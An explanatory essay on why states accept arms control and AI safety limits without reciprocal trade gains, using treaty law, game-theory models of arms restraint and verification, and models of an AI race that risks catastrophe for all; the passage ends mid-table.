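# Why states commit to arms control and AI safety limits with no reciprocal trade gain

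## The puzzle of treaties that bring no trade in return

A treaty is a written agreement through which states take on legal obligations. More than 50,000 existed at the start of this century, according to legal scholar Oona Hathaway's *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007). They govern matters as different as import duties, the conduct of war and the treatment of prisoners. No higher authority can force a state to join one. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951) treats it as settled law that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Each membership is therefore a government's decision, which scholars of law and politics try to explain.

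States have a clear reason to join trade treaties. Suppose two countries each charge a 20 percent duty on the other's goods and agree to cut it to 5 percent. Exporters in both countries sell more, so each government can show what it gained in return for its cut. This exchange also makes the treaty fairly easy to enforce. If one country raises its duty again, the other can do the same, and exporters in the first country will complain.

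A government that joins an agreement to limit weapons, protect human rights or restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) gives up some freedom of action but gains no access to other parties' markets in return.

### Three kinds of payoff

Treaties differ in what a state gets from the other parties. In a tariff agreement, it gets a reciprocal trade gain, which is a benefit of the same kind as the one it grants.

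A missile limit depends on mutual restraint. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Americans became safer because the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles, not because the United States scrapped its own, but Washington could get the Soviet cuts only by accepting the same limit.

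The Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987, is a non-reciprocal commitment, meaning that its value to a state does not depend on what other parties do. As Hathaway summarises it, members promise not to inflict severe physical or mental pain to extract information or a confession, to punish or to intimidate. They owe this duty largely to people under their own control, so one government's promise gives other governments nothing they can use.

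Lawyers draw a similar distinction, which Pauwelyn's *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations* (2003) traces to Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted reports on treaty law for the United Nations in the 1950s. Fitzmaurice separated treaties into three kinds. In "reciprocal" treaties, parties exchange benefits in pairs. In "interdependent" treaties, such as those on disarmament, each party's performance depends on everyone else's. In "integral" treaties, such as the Genocide Convention, each party's duty stands whatever the others do. Pauwelyn quotes the International Court's earlier statement that parties to the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it, only "a common interest".

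The difference matters in practice when a state breaks the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by a breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as with disarmament, any of the others may suspend it towards everyone. The convention rules out suspending provisions that protect human beings in humanitarian treaties. These rules closely match states' incentives. A state can respond to a tariff with its own tariff, or to a forbidden missile with its own missile, though by then little remains of the arms treaty. It cannot sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, which is why Hathaway dismisses tit-for-tat retaliation as a way to enforce human rights treaties.

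### How Hathaway and Simmons state the puzzle

*The Cost of Commitment* (Hathaway, 2003) gives the standard statement of the problem. Under a human rights treaty, a state lets outsiders inspect how it treats its own citizens, which governments usually resist, and receives in return only other governments' promises not to harm their own people. Hathaway cites cases that do not fit the explanation that governments join the Convention against Torture because they oppose torture. Afghanistan and Colombia, both known for regular state torture, ratified it in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland, with much better records, waited until the second half of the 1990s. About 40 percent of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified, roughly the same share as among countries with none.

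The political scientist Beth Simmons writes in *Why Commit?* that these agreements restrict governments while offering them "no clear reciprocal benefits". Theories of cooperation based on reciprocity treat a treaty as a contract, she argues, but these treaties give governments nothing in exchange. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) quotes Nigel Rodley, a former legal adviser to Amnesty International, who asked, "Why do states give us these whips to flagellate themselves with?" The whips are the legal claims that citizens, courts and campaigners can use against a government once it has ratified. Specialists later met to discuss the book, and Simmons (2012) reports in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* that one of the two issues that troubled them most was why states ratify treaties that stimulate demands for compliance.

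Hathaway treats arms control agreements as easy to explain because, like trade and non-aggression pacts, they give their members "obvious reciprocal benefits". In a footnote, she adds that this explanation may be neither correct nor complete, and cites research suggesting that some governments sign agreements with the International Monetary Fund to push unpopular reforms through at home. So governments may join even treaties with a visible exchange for reasons that have little to do with the other party.

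Her contrast is right but incomplete. A state that accepts a missile limit does get something in return, so the puzzle is weaker for arms control than for human rights. The puzzle also takes a different form, and one difficulty is trust. Exporters quickly notice when a foreign customs office raises a duty, but a missile may stay hidden for years, and the state that hides it gains an edge over the one that kept its word. Monitoring, or checking whether the other party is keeping the agreement, reduces the danger. But inspectors thorough enough to find a hidden launcher may also learn how to destroy the permitted ones.

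Free-riding also becomes a problem when a treaty has many parties. Members of a tariff agreement can deny its benefits to outsiders, but members of a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests cannot. A state that stays out is still exposed to less fallout and keeps its freedom to test, so it has little reason to join. Two rivals bargaining over missiles do not face this problem, since neither will disarm unless the other does.

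Whether limits on AI benefit a government without reciprocity may depend on what it fears. If it fears a rival's military systems, limiting its own helps only when the rival accepts the limits too. But a government that fears losing control of a system built in its own laboratories gains something from limiting them even if no other country follows.

### Joining, qualifying and leaving

"Joining" a treaty can refer to several legal acts that are often confused. A state that signs a treaty declares that it intends to become a party. While it decides whether to ratify, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's duties do not yet apply to it. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. A state may ratify decades after signing, or never.

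Even a ratified treaty has no force until it meets its own conditions, usually a set number of ratifications. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the broadest United Nations (UN) treaty on those rights, needed 35 ratifications, which took ten years to collect, according to Simmons. Some treaties also include optional commitments. A member of the Convention against Torture, for example, may separately agree to let a UN committee hear complaints from other states or from individuals who say they are victims. States that ratify a treaty but decline these options accept much less scrutiny than states that take them.

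A reservation is a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for itself. Traditionally, a reservation was valid only if every other party accepted it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice relaxed that rule for the Genocide Convention, partly because the drafters wanted very wide participation and partly because they had settled the text by majority votes, which left some states with clauses they had opposed. The Court allowed reservations that were compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, a test now in the Vienna Convention. In a treaty between two nuclear rivals, however, a reservation reopens the bargain.

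Arms control treaties commonly let a party lawfully withdraw after a few months' notice if it decides, by its own judgement, that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Convention against Torture requires a year's notice but does not require a reason.

Journalists often describe political declarations and UN General Assembly resolutions as if they were treaties. A political declaration sets out what the governments endorsing it intend to do, but it creates no legal duty and they need not ratify it. A General Assembly resolution is generally only a recommendation, so a state that votes for it has not bound itself to anything. (The Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members.) Simmons grants that non-binding texts sometimes raise expectations much as treaties do, but points out that courts in some countries can enforce a treaty. A government that endorses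 every declaration on a subject but refuses every treaty has therefore revealed something about the burdens it expects a treaty to bring.

### The candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that the government believes in the treaty and already does, or intends to do, what it requires. Simmons regards this as one of the main reasons states ratify human rights treaties. If it were the only reason, states with good records would join first and states with bad records would stay out, but the Convention against Torture does not fit that pattern. The table lists nine other explanations and what one would expect to observe if each were true.

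| Explanation | Why a state joins | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | The other side's limit makes it safer | Rivals accept limits together, insist on monitoring, and leave when they believe the other is cheating |
| Fear of shared catastrophe | It wants to prevent a disaster that would harm it whoever caused it | Support rises after near-disasters, and some states limit themselves before their rivals do |
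| Lock-in | The government wants to bind its successors | New and fragile democracies choose the commitments that are hardest to escape |
| Domestic enforcement | Citizens who want the treaty kept can use courts and legislatures to hold the government to it | Where courts and legislatures are strong, governments with poor records stay out; where they are weak, the record makes little difference |
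| Outside rewards | Aid, trade, investment or praise follows | Benefits rise after ratification, and states that need them most join soonest |
| Signalling | Joining shows good intentions, because an insincere government would find the promise too costly | Governments without a track record join early, and outsiders then treat them with more trust |
| Acculturation | Comparable states have joined and membership has become expected | Ratifications cluster by region and among states with many international ties |
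| Military advantage | The limit hurts its rivals more than itself | States accept limits on weapons they lack or no longer need, and refuse limits where they lead |
| A promise that costs nothing | Nothing happens to a state that breaks its word | Nearly every state joins quickly, including the worst offenders, and behaviour does not change |

Several of these explanations predict the same pattern of ratification. Neighbouring countries may ratify one after another because they have absorbed a shared standard, as acculturation implies. They may also do so because they want smoother relations with the neighbours they trade with, which is how Hathaway explains regional clustering in her theory of domestic enforcement and outside reactions. Counting ratifications by region cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

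Lock-in and signalling also overlap, because both predict that new regimes will be among the early joiners. But lock-in, which the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed to explain Europe's human rights system after the Second World War, applies to governments with democratic gains to protect. Hathaway expects any regime less than ten years old to join more readily, democratic or not, because it wants to distance itself from its predecessor. New dictatorships that ratify would therefore be evidence for signalling and against lock-in. Neither idea easily explains why governments ratify and then carry on as before, which *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) describes as common.

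That pattern is the best evidence that governments give up nothing by making these promises. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argue that governments often ratify as "window dressing" and sometimes behave worse afterwards. Simmons replies that if treaties were meaningless, every government would ratify all of them promptly, and they do not. This counts against the claim that governments benefit from joining and give up nothing, but it counts less against the claim that joining hardly matters either way, since an indifferent government has no reason to hurry.

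Outside rewards were long the most widely accepted explanation and among the least examined. Nielsen and Simmons (2015) note in *Rewards for Ratification* that nobody had tested this explanation empirically before them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers use formal models to work out what a self-interested state would do, given assumed payoffs. These models can show that an explanation is logically consistent and which quantity it depends on, such as how likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat before a limit is worth accepting, but they cannot show that any government reasoned that way.

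Statistical studies that compare many countries over many years, more than 160 countries in Hathaway's case, can establish which kinds of state join treaties and when. The data show that a state joined, but researchers have to infer why. Simmons distinguishes sincere ratifiers, who expect to comply, from strategic ratifiers, who want short-term approval and risk the later consequences, but both look the same in the data. She also describes "false negatives", governments that support a treaty's principles but fail to ratify it because of obstacles at home. Her main example is the United States, which for decades did not ratify a civil rights covenant that closely resembles its own Bill of Rights.

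Studies of whether treaties change behaviour face a selection effect, in which they credit a treaty with conduct its members would have shown without it. As Hathaway recounts, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that governments mostly negotiate treaties they can easily keep, much as orchestras avoid music they cannot play, so high compliance proves little. Studies of missile limits between two great powers face a more basic obstacle, because there are too few historical cases for statistical analysis to be much use.

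Case histories give better evidence of motive, because archives preserve what officials said to each other before they decided. Moravcsik's lock-in theory is based on such records from the 1950s. Simmons finds his account of Europe persuasive but doubts that it extends to other regions and later treaties, a common problem with evidence from individual cases. Officials also chose arguments in their papers to persuade colleagues, and these may not be the reasons they acted on.

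Between 2005 and 2011, Simmons asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees even if this made intelligence harder to collect. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. She reports that people who knew of the commitment held their government to it. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference between them is good evidence that a treaty can change opinion. It is only indirect evidence about why governments join treaties, since the respondents were not deciding whether to ratify one.

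The main evidence on military AI and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) is the public record of votes, endorsements, signatures and refusals. This record shows what governments will accept in public and how legally binding a commitment they will make. But a government gives up little by voting for a resolution, and may do so for almost any of the reasons in the table.

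## Game models of restraint between rival states

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars use it to find when two rival states would both keep to a limit on weapons.

Game models of restraint usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each decide whether to build a new weapon, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much one state values each outcome. The other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

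| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State arms | 5 | 1 |

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, arming yields 5 instead of 3, and if the rival arms, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back does not change this result, because each state would still gain by breaking its promise.

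### When the game repeats

Real rivals face this choice year after year, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. The harshest version is the "grim strategy", in which a state holds back until its rival arms and then arms for ever. Whether this threat is enough to prevent arming depends on how much a government cares about the future. Let d be the weight it puts on next year's payoff, where 1 means next year matters as much as this year and 0 means it does not matter at all.

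A state that always holds back gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what a state gains from one round of cheating. The bottom is the gap between the payoffs from cheating successfully and from an arms race. A government that expects to fall from power soon, or thinks war is coming anyway, has a low d and is more likely to cheat.

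The calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If it takes k periods to notice, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. With a delay of four periods, d must be at least about 0.84, and with a delay of ten, about 0.93. If the rival instead has a probability p of catching a cheat in each period, restraint is the better choice when d(1 + p) ≥ 1. A government with a d of 0.9 will keep its word even if the chance of detection is only one in nine per period, so inspectors do not have to find every violation.

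Meeting these conditions makes restraint possible but not certain. If each state expects the other to arm, both will keep arming, however patient they are.

### Trust and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would take advantage of a rival that held back. But some states arm only out of fear, and the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, describes them better. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a hare in case the others do the same.

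The arms game becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for arming alone falls from 5 to 2. This fits a state with no wish to dominate its neighbour, which gains little from a military lead and still has to pay for the weapons. Such a state now does best to hold back if its rival does, but should still arm if its rival arms. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q and arming is worth 1 + q, so it holds back when q is at least 0.5. If being caught unarmed would be a disaster, worth −3 rather than 0, q must be at least 0.8. Two states that both want peace may still arm if neither is that confident that the other will hold back.

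Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the stag hunt to explain how states that would all be content with the status quo can end up worse off than necessary. No authority can enforce promises between them, and a policy that benefits everyone if all follow it may ruin a state that follows it alone. The "security dilemma" is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the dilemma as the rational basis for Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security drive each other into competition.

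Jervis expected the security dilemma to be milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A government that builds fixed fortifications alarms its neighbours less than one that builds tanks. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later put this reasoning into formal models, in which a state arms because its rival might be trying to change the status quo by force. A state trusts its rival when q, the probability it assigns to the rival having no such aim, is high enough. It can raise its rival's q by making an arms cut that a government planning an attack would never make.

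### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspectors would learn too much. They reason that good monitoring should make trust unnecessary, since a state that could see every violation as it happened could respond at once, whether its rival was greedy or frightened. Any state can allow such monitoring by letting foreign inspectors in. Fear of cheating therefore cannot fully explain why the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, mostly free of agreed limits.

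Their model has two states. A is worried that B will arm. They are also in dispute over something they could divide, such as territory or influence. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either takes costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of what they dispute.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to costly conflict.
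3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once.
4. If B invested but failed, A detects the attempt with probability τ at the start of the next period. This probability is higher if B is open.

Without a deal, B invests, because once armed it could demand a larger share. A either accepts this or takes its costly action. B also stays closed to inspectors, because they would learn things that could help A in a fight. It isn't trying to hide its investment, since A already knows B will invest, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix.

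In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. Let S be everything the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward. Let G be how much better off B would be with new arms than after being caught and punished. B will keep the deal if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because its arms effort succeeds and becomes public or because it fails and A notices. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. Weapons that B can build quickly, or that would transform the balance of power, need closer monitoring. A limit of one hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters much more when nobody else is supposed to have any.

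Sometimes A's own spies and satellites are enough to show whether B is arming, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed" deal. Otherwise, B has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great B's temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see a violation immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by agreeing.

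Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see air defences, stockpiles and command posts. The better the monitoring, the more A could gain by using the findings to attack or out-arm B. B must therefore be open enough for A to trust that B is complying, but not so open that B can no longer trust A to keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible. This transparency-security tradeoff arises because A cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. When both states can arm and inspect, a severe tradeoff for either one is enough to rule out a deal.

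The tradeoff between verifying a treaty and protecting military secrets depends on what the treaty limits. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing the rest of a country's defences. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space and time, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing on a military base. Verifying a ban on this step would require inspecting many more sensitive sites. The tradeoff also depends on the country. Inspections pose less risk to a state with a free press and civilian-owned plants than to one where the army runs the factories and the government hides its weaknesses.

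### Iraq, the interwar navies and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings, starting with Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It had hidden such work before, so American intelligence could not tell from outside whether it had stopped. Only very intrusive inspections would have settled the question. But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed was at a site of this kind. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discuss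 whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

This is strong evidence that Iraq feared what inspectors would learn, but it only partly fits the model. The model assumes that each side knows how much the other would lose by opening up to inspection, but senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would have been avoided without the tradeoff. This is harder to accept, because Washington wanted Saddam gone and might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

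The second setting is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain did not want anyone to see how low its military stocks had fallen. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise under the Locarno Treaty to defend it against Germany.

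Naval monitoring worked less well than this suggests. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, list many violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced, and the battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier. One historian they cite concludes that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could not detect small excesses but consider them marginal. Yamato's excess was large, although Japan began building the ship in 1937, after leaving the treaty system. The case supports the narrower claim that governments signed because they believed they could count battleships from outside.

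Both superpowers understood the tradeoff early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations that failed with two later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) therefore limited launchers without any inspections and did not limit missiles directly.

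The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily lose track of. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. In the second round, the negotiators focused on the narrower problem of distinguishing a banned Soviet missile from a similar-looking permitted one made in the same factory. American officials proposed a factory sensor that could detect departing missiles of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

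These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the evidence because the rivals stayed the same while the monitoring problem changed, but other things changed too. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in the appendix that the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow a separate reason to refuse. The INF breakthrough came under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who changed much else in relations with Washington. The arms races in the three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending better monitoring would have prevented.

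Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the main difficulty is getting both sides to want a deal, and that monitoring matters only after that. Leaders compare the shared benefit of avoiding an arms race with the concessions they would have to make, and today's great powers have had no scare like the Cuban missile crisis to make the benefit feel urgent. Each also fears that if it looks keen on arms control, the other will demand political concessions, such as over Ukraine. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, governments have to see a large enough gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint (3) and an arms race (1) before they will negotiate over inspectors.

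### Technologies with civilian uses

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and a state can use one to hide the other. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask when this makes agreement impossible. They rate 24 technologies on two features. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors need to look. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see. Some technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases.

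| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: states agreed limits with few monitoring problems | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

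States can limit a technology by treaty even if it has civilian uses, as they have with nuclear technology. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so outsiders have to look inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most of a country's army and industry, so inspectors see little of either. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in the 1960s, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not raise any wider danger to their defences.

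Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone", where inspections need to be intrusive but would expose too much. Space technology had moved into it by the late 1970s. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could identify them fairly easily. Later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In June 1979, while one of these attempts was stalled, they signed a second SALT treaty on missiles. Hostility between them cannot easily explain why they reached agreement on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons.

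Vaynman and Volpe also attribute SALT I to a change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles from similar-looking pads. A decade later, its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, since satellites were useful only if there was a visible difference to record. The wider pattern in the table is only suggestive, because there are few cases and Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the reasons why negotiations succeeded or failed.

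Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, and they conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". A military system and a civilian one may look identical from outside, because any sign of military purpose would be deep in the code. Armed forces and companies are also likely to use AI for so many things that showing the code to a rival could expose other weapons and products.

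This forecast goes beyond their data, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because states have little to gain from jointly limiting them, and they describe AI as an "enabling technology" of this kind. Yet states might gain a great deal from avoiding an AI disaster. The forecast also concerns what software does, but the large data centres used to train frontier AI are physical sites that rivals could count more easily, as they once counted battleships.

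Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour, for example by banning certain attacks rather than the systems that could carry them out. Rivals can often see an attack without inspections. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterwards may be acceptable for an attack on a satellite, but it would be little help against a shared catastrophe.

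### Whether high compliance means much

States keep most of the treaties they join. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young concluded that punishment had little to do with this. They thought most violations come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that the best remedies are advice, technical help and openness.

Downs and colleagues replied that the group had overlooked the selection effect, since states mostly sign treaties they can easily keep. The important measure is a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

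In their model, deeper tariff cuts require the threat of harsher punishment. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to cut it. If they put a weight of 0.95 on the next period, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying. The same can happen with weapons. If a stricter limit raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4 but the payoff for arming alone from 5 to 8, the minimum d would rise from 0.5 to about 0.57.

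The early missile treaties fit this argument. SALT I froze launchers for land-based missiles when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II allowed total warheads to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, where commitments became much deeper, governments also strengthened enforcement. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, made it far harder for a country to block retaliation against its own violations.

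Later arms treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither treaty had formal penalties. Downs and colleagues are inclined to count both as deep treaties with little enforcement, but they question how deep the treaties were, because the Soviet system that would have kept building the missiles no longer exists. This answer is weak for the INF Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

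A better answer is that an arms treaty does not need written penalties, because each side can punish the other by rearming. Downs and colleagues accept that enforcement can be informal in this way. But if an unspoken threat counts as enforcement, it is hard to imagine a deep and lasting arms treaty that would disprove their claim that deep cooperation needs enforcement.

Chayes and Chayes argue that openness is enough to deter cheating, since a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from a violation. Downs and colleagues respond that discovery matters only because of how the other side reacts. The repeated game supports Downs and colleagues, because a state whose cheating was seen by everyone but never answered would keep collecting a payoff of 5 in every period.

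A treaty can succeed despite a poor record of compliance. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. Yet Coe and Vaynman find that the interwar naval limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade. Even governments that exceeded the limits probably built less than they would have without them.

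## Game models of an AI race that could end in catastrophe for all

In an ordinary arms race, getting ahead usually makes a state safer. A race to build very powerful AI could be different, because a system its makers cannot control might harm them along with everyone else. Models of such a race usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

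An AI race might also end permanently. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of later retaliation sustains restraint. A state that won an AI race outright might never face that retaliation, so most models treat the race as a single round.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equally capable states each choose whether to race or to pause until the technology is safe. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. Each racer adds an independent 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and leaves each state with a loss of C.

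If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses can expect 0.5. A state that races can expect 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C. Racing is better when C is below 0.265/0.15, which is about 1.77.

If the rival races, a state that pauses can expect 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C, or 0.085 − 0.15C. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85², or about 72 percent, and the state can expect 0.361 − 0.2775C. Racing is therefore better than pausing against a racing rival when C is below about 2.17.

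| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races alone | 0.615 | 0.465 | 0.315 |
| Both race | 0.084 | −0.194 | −0.471 |
| It pauses alone | −0.065 | −0.215 | −0.365 |
| Best choice | Race | Whatever the rival does | Pause |

When C is below 1.77, racing is always best and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.77 and 2.17, the race is a stag hunt, so mutual pause and mutual race are both stable. At a C of 2, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to pause. At a C of 1.9, that threshold rises to 63%.

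When C is above 2.17, a state should pause even if its rival races, because the danger added by racing outweighs the better chance of winning. It still has good reason to want a treaty. When C is 3, its expected payoff is −0.365 if it pauses alone and 0.5 if its rival pauses too.

### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest will lead states to a moratorium if their fear of losing control of superintelligence is strong enough. Opponents of a pause often assume instead that racing is always in a state's interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

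Their model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and four main quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the Frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. Roussel and colleagues measure it against the value of a safe win and allow it to exceed 1.
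- Technological uncertainty, σ, represents doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

Each state chooses a safety level, s. Pausing sets s to 1 and carries no risk. Racing sets s to 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Unlike in the worked example, a state that races and loses adds no risk.

If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). That probability is one half for equal rivals and approaches 1 as the lead grows. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With a σ of 0.1, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins about 82 percent of the time.

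The appendix derives the levels of C at which each state should stop racing. Let L be the probability that a state loses when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

The Frontrunner and the Laggard each have both thresholds, and the Laggard's are higher because its L is larger. Comparing C with these four thresholds gives four possible "worlds".

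| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The feared catastrophe outweighs anything either could gain by racing |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were confident that the other would |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | The Frontrunner can afford caution, and the Laggard sees a chance to overtake |

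For equal rivals, the formulas give the following boundaries in the three settings that Roussel and colleagues chart. The states are in the Trust world when C is between the two values.

| Setting | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
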